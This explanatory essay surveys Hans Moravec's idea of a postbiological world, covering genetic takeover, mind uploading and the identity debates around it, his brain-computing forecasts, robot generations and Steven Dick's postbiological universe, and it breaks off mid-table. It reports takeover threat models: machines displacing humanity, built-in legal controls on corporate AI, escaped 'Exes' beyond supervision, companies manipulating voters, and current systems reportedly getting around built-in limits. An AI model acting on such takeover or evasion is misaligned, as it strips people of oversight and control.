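# The postbiological world: Hans Moravec's idea of intelligence passing from organisms to machines

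## What "postbiological" means

"Postbiological" describes an intelligence that no longer depends on living bodies or genes, or a world that such intelligence leads. Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, brought the word into discussions of artificial intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast that robots would match human ability in about forty years and that thinking machines would carry on human culture without human beings. The historian of science Steven Dick later applied the word to the whole universe. Some people who would welcome AI in humanity's place now count Moravec as a forerunner, though a person can expect machines to take over and still dread it.

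In the book's prologue, Moravec wrote that what lies ahead is a future best described as "postbiological" or even "supernatural", rather than oblivion. In that future, humanity finds itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that need constant care, and expected them to grow within a century into beings as complex as people, and then into something more. He also complained that people today are "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", a line Leithauser (1989) quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review of the book for The New Yorker. A person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, but most of what the person has learned is lost at death.

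No use of "postbiological" before 1988 is well known, but that does not show that Moravec coined it. The idea is older. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the writer Samuel Butler headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". Writing four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Butler treated machines as a constantly evolving kind of mechanical life and suggested that they might supplant humans as the dominant species. He ended by calling for war against them. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, and he reworked the material in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). A century later the idea had become less whimsical. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick credits Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway with raising it in 1966 in connection with life beyond Earth. Moravec added an account of what exactly passes from organisms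 to machines.

### Genetic takeover

Moravec took that account from a theory of the origin of life by the Glasgow chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things on Earth to evolve were clay crystals. A clay crystal grows by adding layers, and irregularities in one layer can recur in the next, so a crystal that breaks apart passes its pattern to the pieces. Patterns that helped crystals grow and spread would have become common. On this hypothesis, some clays also assembled organic molecules that were useful to them, including the forerunners of DNA. Once these forerunners could copy themselves, they carried information better than the clay did, and life continued without it. Cairns-Smith called this replacement of one carrier of inherited information by another a genetic takeover.

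Nobody has shown that life began this way. Moravec needed the story only as a precedent, and his claim about the present doesn't depend on it. He made that claim in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, a 1987 paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos.

For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Then nervous systems appeared that could learn. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, described this learning as a faster kind of evolution, because trying something new no longer required a new body. Animals began to teach one another by example, and humans by language. Printing spread knowledge faster, and people now depend on a vast stock of it outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, skills and tools that people pass on through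 learning and records. Moravec conceded that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", just as the first organic molecules would have depended on clay. But machines do a growing share of maintaining and extending it. Moravec wrote that "the new genetic takeover will be complete" when machines know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

Research on human evolution gives this partial support. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue, according to Nautilus, that culture has already overtaken genes as the main force shaping human evolution, because useful practices spread faster than useful genes. Their argument concerns the middle of Moravec's story, in which humans still carry the culture, and does not show whether culture could ever do without them. A blog post, *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*,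 describes a mathematical study of cultural transmission that concludes culture cannot escape genetic evolution. The two findings conflict less with Moravec, and with each other, than they seem to. As long as organisms carry culture, natural selection can act on the organisms and so constrain culture. Moravec's test describes the point at which the carriers no longer have genes for selection to act on.

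### A definition and four hard cases

By that test, an intelligence is postbiological if it could go on thinking, keep itself in repair, and build and improve its successors without any living organisms or genes. A world is postbiological once such intelligences lead it, whether or not people still live there. The definition concerns only whether an intelligence needs biology, not where it came from, how clever it is or whether it is conscious.

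By the definition, a genetically engineered superhuman would not be postbiological, however brilliant, because DNA would still have to build every new body. Moravec granted that designers might give such people better brains and bodies fit for space. But they would still consist of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and they would think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called the result "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moravec expected biotechnology and engineering to merge, so that robots would contain living material wherever it was useful. A robot with living parts would still be postbiological if it could replace them with something else.

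A human brain in a robot body isn't postbiological either, because the person dies when the neurons do. Moravec objected to this option for a different reason, which was that it would cure most physical weaknesses but leave the brain's limited intelligence unchanged.

An uploaded person, whose mind runs as a program on a computer, is harder to classify. The upload can think without neurons, but it still depends on living bodies if human technicians have to replace failing parts. It becomes postbiological only when machines can maintain its hardware, regardless of its human memories and temperament.

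The last case is an AI that learned from human writing and needs people to run its power stations. It has inherited a great deal of culture and contains no living tissue, but it is not postbiological because it depends on people. The same is true of today's AI systems. John Kemeny, a computing pioneer and president of Dartmouth College, thought that such an arrangement might be permanent. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* reported that he imagined two species in symbiosis, with people supplying the computer with electricity, spare parts and reproduction. Even if the computers far outthought people, the takeover would still be incomplete. The threshold would also be hard to notice, because the definition would apply as soon as robots were able to run the power stations, even if people kept the jobs and little looked different.

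"Posthuman" and "transhuman" do not mean the same as "postbiological". "Posthuman" is older and broader. The Oxford English Dictionary traces it to a 1916 discussion of eugenics, according to NYU Press' *Posthuman*. A posthuman can be flesh and blood, as in a 2002 novel by Lois McMaster Bujold, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in which a caste of lords is breeding a "post-human race". A transhuman begins as a person. The lexicographer Jesse Sheidlower (2026), in *transhumanism*, cites a definition of a transhuman as someone whose abilities have grown so far, through genetic engineering or cybernetic additions, that others regard them as a different species. An AI that was never human is therefore not transhuman, though it may be postbiological.

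"Superintelligent" describes a machine's ability. The mathematician I. J. Good, quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Such a machine might still need human engineers every day, and then it would not be postbiological. A colony of machines with modest minds would be postbiological if the machines could repair and copy themselves.

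### Two routes, and the robot surgeon

A world could become postbiological in two ways. Machines descended from human culture might leave people behind, as the takeover argument has it, or people might move into machines. Moravec called this move transmigration, though it is now usually called mind uploading. His motive was personal. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, presented transmigration as a remedy for the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area. Three years later he wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if one spent it listening to such machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

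The route through machine descendants depends only on machines being able to do what minds do. Transmigration also requires that the mind in the machine be the same person who lay down on the operating table. Moravec's best-known thought experiment is meant to make that second premise believable.

The patient lies awake, with an anesthetized skull, beside a computer that has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the first few millimeters of tissue and detect the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how brains work, to write a program that imitates this top layer. The computer runs the program on the same inputs that the tissue receives, and the surgeon corrects it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.

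The patient then gets a button that, while pressed, makes electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons and send the program's signals instead. The patient presses and releases it repeatedly, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts, but its output no longer has any effect, and the surgeon cuts it away. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimeter and starts on the next layer, whose program exchanges signals with both the first program and the remaining brain. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient looks out from a new body in "the style, color, and material of your choice".

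In the 1986 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers, but the logic is the same. If no single step destroys the person, and the patient can check each step from the inside, there seems to be no point at which the person could have been lost. The strength of this argument depends on how close the match is at each layer. Corry Shores (2009), in *Do Posthumanists Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, identifies Moravec's admission that the match is only "nearly perfect" as a weakness. Small errors in one layer would become inputs to all the others.

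The story relies on a theory that Moravec called pattern identity, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He contrasted it with body identity, the view that a person lasts only as long as the body's material does. As Shores reports, Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that metabolism has replaced every atom of a newborn's body by middle age, so only the pattern can have lasted. This argument counts against the view that a person's survival depends on particular atoms, but much less against the view that it depends on a living organism. Organisms routinely survive a slow change of atoms, whereas the surgeon's patient ends up with no organism at all.

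### Whether the copy is the person

Moravec himself raised the obvious objection that the machine may sincerely believe it is the patient but is a deluded impostor, and that if the procedure destroyed the original, the surgeon has killed the patient.

Moravec answered by comparing a person to a message. He typed the sentence "I am not jelly" and followed it from his brain through the keyboard and circuits into many printed books. He argued that there is still only one message, which survives until the last copy is gone. Likewise, if a machine makes two copies of someone and immediately destroys one, he thought nobody has died, because everything that person might have thought or done remains possible. But people, unlike sentences, keep changing. If both copies live for a year, they become two people, and in his view destroying either would be murder. Moravec thought a person with a recent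 backup would still feel dread in mortal danger, which he attributed to an "evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past".

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson uses this doubling to challenge the idea that uploading moves a person into a computer. (Transhumanism is the movement that wants people to use technology to exceed their biological limits.) Suppose a clinic uploads one patient into two computers. Each resulting person has the same claim to be the patient. But if both were the patient, they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. If a double upload fails to move the patient, a single upload should fail too, because the same thing happens to the brain in both cases.

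Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by adding a rule that a person survives only if there is no second copy. Olson finds the rule arbitrary, and it has odd results. Under this rule, if a scan left a patient's brain unharmed but created a duplicate elsewhere, the patient would cease to exist and nobody would know.

He also imagines two societies that each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. One wants to bring the philosopher back, while the other, out of kindness, wants only a replica to question. Both would have to do the same thing, and if pattern identity is right, there is no difference between the man and his replica.

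Moravec's message comparison does not remove this difficulty, but it shows what he would have to give up. A message is a type, which can exist in many places at once, whereas we ordinarily treat a person as one particular thing with one future. Moravec was willing to abandon that view of a person. He described a backup tape as holding "a slightly different person", which makes identity a matter of degree, and he expected minds to trade memories until the idea of a separate "you" grew fuzzy. Someone who accepts this can dismiss Olson's logic, but it leaves a much weaker version of the promise that first made the surgery attractive, that you and not merely someone like you will wake in the new body. Working layer by layer doesn't restore that promise, since anyone could copy the finished program the next day.

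### Whether the program has a mind

A different objection applies even if nobody cares about copies. Perhaps nothing wakes up in the new body at all.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and found the surgery horrific. He wrote that a patient might not notice the loss of one small piece of cortex, and that as more was removed, less of the self would remain to notice. Awareness could fade while the patient went on pressing the button. This is a serious problem for the button test, because the only witness is the person whose awareness is in doubt, and a faithful simulation will report that all is well whether or not the patient is still aware. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the best answer for Moravec's side. If experience faded while the brain's functions stayed intact, the patient would be attentive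 and rational but completely wrong about his or her own feelings. Chalmers thought this implausible, but he did not show that it was impossible.

Penrose complained too that Moravec never told readers he was taking one side of a dispute. He set out three positions, which have very different consequences for a postbiological world:

| Position | Can a computer do what a mind does? | Does running the program produce consciousness? |
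|---|---|---|
| "Strong AI", which Moravec assumed | Yes | Yes |
| John Searle's | Yes, in principle | No |
| Penrose's own | No, not a computer of the present kind | No |

If Penrose was right, neither route is open to computers as we know them. Machines can still take over if Searle was right, and Penrose drew the bleak conclusion that "insentient robots" would then rule the planet. The achievements of machines can count for or against Penrose's view, which makes a prediction about their performance, but they cannot refute Searle, who allowed that a program might behave exactly as a person does.

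Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued for his view with the Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies look fluent to people outside, but he understands none of them. According to Searle, a computer running a program doesn't understand its output either.

In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, Moravec (1999) replied that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the person is only one small part of this huge paper machine, and that the understanding lies in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Moravec answered the objection that such understanding exists only in the eye of an observer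 by saying that a mind is itself an observer. We attribute to people the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings, and a machine with that ability can attribute feelings to itself.

The reply about the cog is good because nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. The argument from self-attribution is weaker, because a program can describe itself as being in pain, but the dispute is over whether it feels any. Moravec also made Searle's position seem easier to dismiss than it was by suggesting that Searle traced feeling to the unique substance of human brains. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle had denied that consciousness requires neurons as such. He claimed that anything conscious must share whatever causal powers allow brains to produce consciousness, and he did not think that running a program was enough to supply them.

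Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam also worried that if a mind exists wherever something can be interpreted as one, then even the moving particles of a rock contain a mind under a sufficiently contrived interpretation. Moravec accepted this. He wrote that such minds may exist, but that we will never meet them because the interpretations are too complex for us to use. His answer is consistent, but it leaves less difference between the surgeon's computer and a rock. If a rock already contains every mind under some interpretation, the computer differs mainly in that other people can talk to the patient inside it.

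### Hayles on the missing body

The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), questions an assumption that Moravec shared with much of computer science. She traces it to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and to Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener's formal definition of information as distinct from whatever carries it. After that, she writes, it was a small step to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could pour from one container into another unchanged. She calls the robot surgeon the "Moravec test", which was meant to show that machines can house a human consciousness, as Turing's was meant to show that they can think. The scenario struck her, in words that *Self and Skin* quotes, as "a roboticist's dream" and a nightmare. She objects that the particular character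 of thought depends on the body that does the thinking.

Moravec paid somewhat more attention to bodies than this suggests. His definition of a person mentions the process in "head and body", and his patient wakes up with a new body. But he did assume that one body will do as well as another, and on this point his own description of life after the surgery supports Hayles. The patient turns up a speed control and thinks a thousand times faster, which leaves time to research whether to catch a falling object. Boredom normally keeps people from wasting their time, but at this speed it might cripple the patient, who adjusts the program so that it sets in much later. The patient also needs more memory, because a month now feels like most of a century. Moravec presented these changes as liberating, but they also show how the patient's character had depended on the speed and limits of a human brain.

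## Moravec's argument that machines will take over from people

Moravec proposed transmigration for individuals who wanted to keep up with the machines. His argument that such machines would arrive, and would take over whether or not anyone joined them, doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity. He never set out this argument formally, but *Mind Children*, its sequel *Robot* (1999) and his articles and interviews contain four premises. Cheap computers will match the processing power of the brain. Software that can use this power will follow, with robotics in the lead. Competition will then push people out of the work that keeps society running. Nobody can prevent this, so the takeover is inevitable.

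### Computers as powerful as a brain

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked on a camera-guided cart that moved one meter at a time, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes between moves while its computer processed the camera's images. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theory. Moravec came to think that the field needed more computing power, and he wanted to work out how much human-level intelligence would require.

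He based his estimate on the retina, because researchers understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system and robot-vision programs did roughly the same job. The optic nerve has a million fibers. Each reports on a spot, an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, which gives:

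1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and so estimated the whole brain's computing power at ten trillion instructions per second. That was 10,000 times the speed of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and about a million times that of a desktop machine.

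He then plotted how much calculation a dollar had bought since 1900, counting the operator's wages for the early mechanical calculators. The amount had grown about a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain takes about 27 years and a millionfold gain takes 40. Moravec wrote that a supercomputer would get there in "a little over twenty years" and that a personal computer would need forty. His supercomputer estimate is sooner than his rate implies.

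Supercomputers exceeded both figures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec reported that several had passed ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. His earlier forecasts had been much less accurate. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could supply enough computing power in ten years, and his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Those forecasts depended on somebody paying for a giant machine. By the time he wrote *Mind Children*, he no longer expected that and instead counted on prices falling.

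In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain to 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He now scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume alone. But computers had begun to improve faster, so he still expected home machines to reach the target before 2030. *Robot* uses the same estimate.

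The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate", which is fair for speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, can perform about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. But this is a peak figure for one kind of work, while Moravec took his MIPS from tests of ordinary programs, which run much more slowly. The card also has far too little memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which is about 3,000 times the card's 32 gigabytes.

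Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others replied to Moravec's 1998 estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain, because it is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do more computing in the same volume. His rough count of signals between groups of cortical cells was 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec conceded that the retina was not typical, but said that his estimate could be either too high or too low. An underestimate of this size would not change the forecast much. It would add 13 years if computing power grew a thousandfold every 20 years, and fewer than seven at the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s.

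Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, made a more damaging objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which stages an imaginary argument with Moravec in 1988. He argues that knowing when computers will match the brain's processing power doesn't show when anyone will build a mind. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use the date of the first 20-watt computer to predict when machines will become intelligent. How much computing a mind needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing, so it can't be determined from the brain that evolution produced.

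The essay is somewhat unfair to Moravec. It says he predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when a supercomputer would be fast enough, although *Mind Children* put human equivalence forty years away. Moravec expected the owners of the first such supercomputers to use them for physics, since nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of real ones were available. He expected humanlike machines to arrive when their brains would cost about $1,000. But this changes the argument, because cheap hardware lets many people try many ideas, and the forecast then depends on how many tries success will take, which cannot be estimated from the retina.

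### Robots first, then reasoning

Hanson, an economist, had made a similar point in 1998. Many AI researchers believed they were held back by how little their programs knew, which faster computers would not necessarily fix. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the savings on faster machines for the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries, because luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still lacked the number of trials needed, which nobody knew.

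Moravec was optimistic because evolution had already produced intelligence once, and engineers could follow its path. He thought robotics would do this fastest. The reasoning programs of the 1980s had no common sense, so a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car might prescribe an antibiotic. He wrote that artificial neural networks were at their best in simple learning of the kind slugs do. A robot, by contrast, had to deal with the physical world from the start, as animals did.

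*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes four generations of "universal robots", which would change jobs by changing programs. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* illustrates the first three with a machine that keeps banging its elbow while it makes beef Stroganoff.

| Period | Power in MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finding its way and handling objects | The owner moves the robot or begs for new software |
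| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure | After many bumps, the robot uses its other hand |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating its surroundings | The robot practices in simulation and gets it right the first time |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning about the simulation | The robot writes its own program from a stated goal |

The last figure may be a mistake. It is below the ten million MIPS that Moravec then thought matched the computing power of a brain, and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives 30 million instead.

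By this timetable, robots should now be simulating household jobs before doing them. In April 2026 Moravec, aged 77 and long retired from public life, let a journalist visit him at home in Pennsylvania. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published an account of the visit in July, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). Moravec told the journalist that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. In questions written that spring, Gwern described robotics as still confined to the factory. That is a slight overstatement, given the vacuum cleaner and the driverless taxis in several American cities, but each of those machines does only one job. Moravec expected his first generation of robots to cook, weed the lawn and tune up the car.

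Language models meanwhile came to excel at mathematics and programming without a body, which Moravec had partly anticipated. His 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that is slowly flooding as machines improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years. He was right that proving theorems would be easier for machines than physical tasks such as cooking. But he also put social interaction on a peak, although chatbots could hold a conversation long before robots could cook a dish such as Stroganoff.

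Moravec wrongly expected robots to supply the common sense that reasoning programs lacked. Instead, neural networks acquired a great deal of it from text. Huxiu reports that he didn't take these networks seriously in the 1980s, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. To Moravec they looked like a cargo cult, an imitation of a structure that nobody understood. In his 1998 paper, he did foresee that large computers would train such systems once and that every customer would receive a copy that was "born" fully educated.

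The second premise has therefore held up well for thought but poorly for physical work. Physical work matters a great deal here, because a world is postbiological only if machines can build and repair machines, which requires manual skill.

### Competition, pensions and tame companies

*Robot* compares the meeting of people and robots to the joining of the Americas. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north moved into South America, and most of the marsupials there died out. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot firms would bid against one another for materials, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

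Moravec did not expect the market to be completely free. Much of his economic writing describes how voters could hold off the takeover by machines, and it starts from a problem with demand. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services and eventually work mainly to amuse one another. But they can buy food only if money flows back to them from the industries that produce it, and robots don't spend wages on entertainment. In what he called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy.

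Shareholders would still collect dividends, and Moravec expected everyone else to vote themselves a share. In the United States he would have done this through Social Security, with taxes on automated companies subsidizing pensions and the retirement age falling by stages until it reached birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told the artist and writer Dike Blair that he saw "no alternative but retirement", and he accepted redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes". He thought most people would take to idleness easily, since hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon.

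The pensions would last only as long as the companies obeyed. In Moravec's design, a corporate mind has a very powerful part that plans and a much simpler part that sets its goals. Governments would require companies to build the law into the simpler part, perhaps all of corporate law plus human rights provisions. The companies would then have no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would make them act together against any rogue, and antitrust clauses would split those that grew too large. Robots would not vote. People could improve their biology within limits, but anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave Earth.

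These controls would weaken beyond Earth. Companies would move dangerous research into space to escape high taxes, and some of the research divisions would outlive their parent firms. Moravec called these divisions and the former humans "Exes". They would redesign themselves with no voters to supervise them, and neighbors would probably eat any Ex that fell behind, for its matter and useful ideas. In 1995 he told Wired magazine that this wild machinery would eventually reach Earth. It would plunder all the local materials and convert them into machines, according to Elon University's collection of quotations from the interview. Improve the News' *Hans Moravec* quotes him as saying, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." Humanity's comfortable retirement would therefore be temporary, though perhaps long.

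The scheme has problems even before the Exes return. Moravec predicted that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who are supposed to write the companies' laws, so a company that obeyed every law could still learn how to get the laws changed. He also expected firms to leave places that taxed them too heavily, so governments would compete to offer low taxes. He told Blair that international rules could prevent the worst of this, with "a little bit of human collusion".

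Moravec himself now raises the most serious doubt about his plan, which required engineers to program a machine's motives directly. Engineers train neural networks rather than writing them line by line, and Huxiu reports that Moravec now expects built-in limits to work poorly, judging by how today's systems get around them. He still thinks people will have to make way for machines.

In late 2026 humans still own and run companies, and no country pays its whole population a pension from taxes on automated firms, so the competition premise remains a forecast. Even if better robots took people's jobs because they were cheaper, that would not explain how machines came to control property and law. Moravec's own retired humans keep that control for decades without being useful to anyone.

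### Whether anyone could stop it

The prologue to *Mind Children* describes humanity as "swept away by the tide of cultural change". An abstract of *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 Wired profile, says that Moravec considered the outcome both inevitable and desirable. Only the claim of inevitability is part of the forecast.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, disputed Moravec's argument in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000. Joy quoted the passage on the marsupials from *Robot* with alarm. He accepted that robots able to copy themselves might be possible within a few decades, and argued that people should therefore give up the research that led to them, along with the most dangerous work in genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States renounced unilaterally in 1969 and an international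 treaty banned in 1972.

The germ weapons precedent supports Joy only in part. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then ran a huge secret weapons program. Germ weapons are also not profitable, whereas each step toward Moravec's robots would make money for whoever took it. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, especially in commercial laboratories. Still, his example shows that governments sometimes abandon a technology that works, and anyone who claims that a machine takeover is inevitable has to explain why governments could not do so again.

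Moravec argued that competition makes the takeover inevitable, because if one company or country holds back, another goes ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can stop the process alone, but it doesn't show that everyone acting together would fail, and his plan for Earth assumes that they would succeed. In that plan, voters tax superintelligent companies for generations, control their goals, and banish anyone who becomes too powerful. People who could enforce all that could also forbid the unsupervised space colonies from which the final danger comes. If they are too divided to forbid the colonies, they are probably too divided to control the companies, and the long retirement he forecasts for humans would not happen. It is therefore hard to see how the takeover could be inevitable and the retirement secure.

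*Mind Children* does not always treat people as helpless. Moravec writes in its closing pages that humans can choose their goals and guide evolution toward them. He similarly told Wired that designing the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". If the design matters that much, at least how the machines take over is still undecided.

The timing of the takeover may also be open. If governments made every developer wait some months before a new model could help design the next one, they would delay the point at which machines design their successors, a step Moravec expected from his fourth generation. Such a law, if it worked, would postpone the takeover without preventing it. Joy wanted more than that, but people would still have more control over the takeover than they have over a tide.

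In the 2026 interview, Moravec gave a broader reason for thinking that humanity will be replaced. He recalled a debate in Germany with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said that they were discussing the genocide of biological humanity. According to Huxiu, Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it doesn't show when humans will die out or what will succeed them. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. Moravec also said that he had never expected to live to see the postbiological era, and that he no longer wants to upload his mind, because it sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful.

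## Steven Dick's postbiological universe

Steven Dick asked whether Moravec's forecast for Earth might already have come true on other planets. He had been the official historian of NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) until Congress canceled the program in 1993. In *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*, Dick (2003) quoted the prologue of *Mind Children* and argued that machines may already be the usual form of intelligence in the universe.

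SETI researchers had long expected any civilization they found to be far older than ours. Dick complained that they still pictured its members as wiser humans and did not consider how a million years would change a culture. He called thinking about such long-term change "Stapledonian thinking", after Olaf Stapledon, whose novels follow intelligent life over billions of years.

Dick used the term "postbiological universe" to mean one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Such a universe can still contain plenty of bacteria and some biological minds, including ours. His claim is about the universe as it is now, and if the machines he describes exist, some of them may be older than the Earth.

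### Old civilizations and long lives

Dick's argument has three premises: the oldest civilizations could be billions of years old, technological civilizations can last much longer than a century, and cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution.

Dick based his estimates of the age of civilizations on astronomy. Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, it first appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. Adding other astronomers' estimates, Dick gave a range of 1.7 to 8 billion years for the maximum age. The 1.7 billion figure doesn't belong in that range, because it is one astronomer's estimate of the median age of civilizations. Removing it would raise the low end of the range and strengthen Dick's argument.

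How long civilizations last is much less certain. SETI researchers estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by the chances of planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the number of years a technological civilization lasts. The only example is ours, which has had radio for a little over a century. Dick thought that some corner of civilization would survive even a nuclear war. He cited estimates that an impact big enough to bring down civilization happens about every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction every few tens of millions. A civilization that had spread into space might survive those too, and L could then approach the maximum age of a civilization, which is billions of years, though this reasoning doesn't show that any civilization has lasted that long.

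### The Intelligence Principle

Dick's argument depends most on its premise about culture, and he admitted that no accepted theory supports it. Social scientists disagree about whether cultures evolve in a Darwinian way, and even a good theory might not predict where a culture is going. Dick therefore extrapolated from current trends using what he called the Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures change mainly because of the effort to maintain, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence. In Dick's words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

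Dick reasoned that knowledge gives people and societies a competitive advantage, and that greater intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* displace other human species. A society that declined to improve its intelligence would do so "at its own peril". Genetic engineering could raise intelligence, but the structure of the human brain limits how far, so Dick expected artificial intelligence to prevail.

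Dick's conclusion doesn't follow from his principle alone, because a society could keep improving intelligence by building ever better machines that it owns and controls. The physicist Frank Tipler had imagined such a case, in which self-copying machines filled the galaxy but still served a biological species. To conclude that machines would take charge, Dick needs something like Moravec's argument about competition, or the older one by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway. In 1966 they wrote that any society developing highly intelligent automata must accept being dominated by them. The only alternative they saw was to keep the machines distinctly stupider than their makers and to destroy them, or wipe their memories, at regular intervals.

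A society might choose that way out, or refuse to build such machines. Dick raised this objection himself, remarking that the American controversy over abortion is minor beside the replacement of a species. He replied that moral objections may lose their force over the long term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". That is circular, because the objection is that the principle may not hold. A better reply is that a ban on intelligent machines has to survive every century to last. If a civilization has a 1 percent chance in each century of abandoning its ban, only about one such ban in 23,000 would still be in force after 100,000 years.

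Dick (2008), in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, listed further assumptions, among them that strong AI is possible and that culture makes progress in the long run. He conceded that the argument lacks "deductive rigour", but added that the argument for extraterrestrials lacks it too. This is a fair answer to colleagues who generalize from Earth when they expect other species to invent radio, but not to anyone who doubts both inferences. If Penrose was right that computers of the present kind cannot do what minds do, more time would not help either.

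### One civilization in a million

Dick set out the stages by lifetime, counting from roughly the start of the radio and computer age:

| Lifetime in years | Stage | Prospects for a radio search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Possible, but civilizations are scarce |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and organism | Needs a mixture of techniques |
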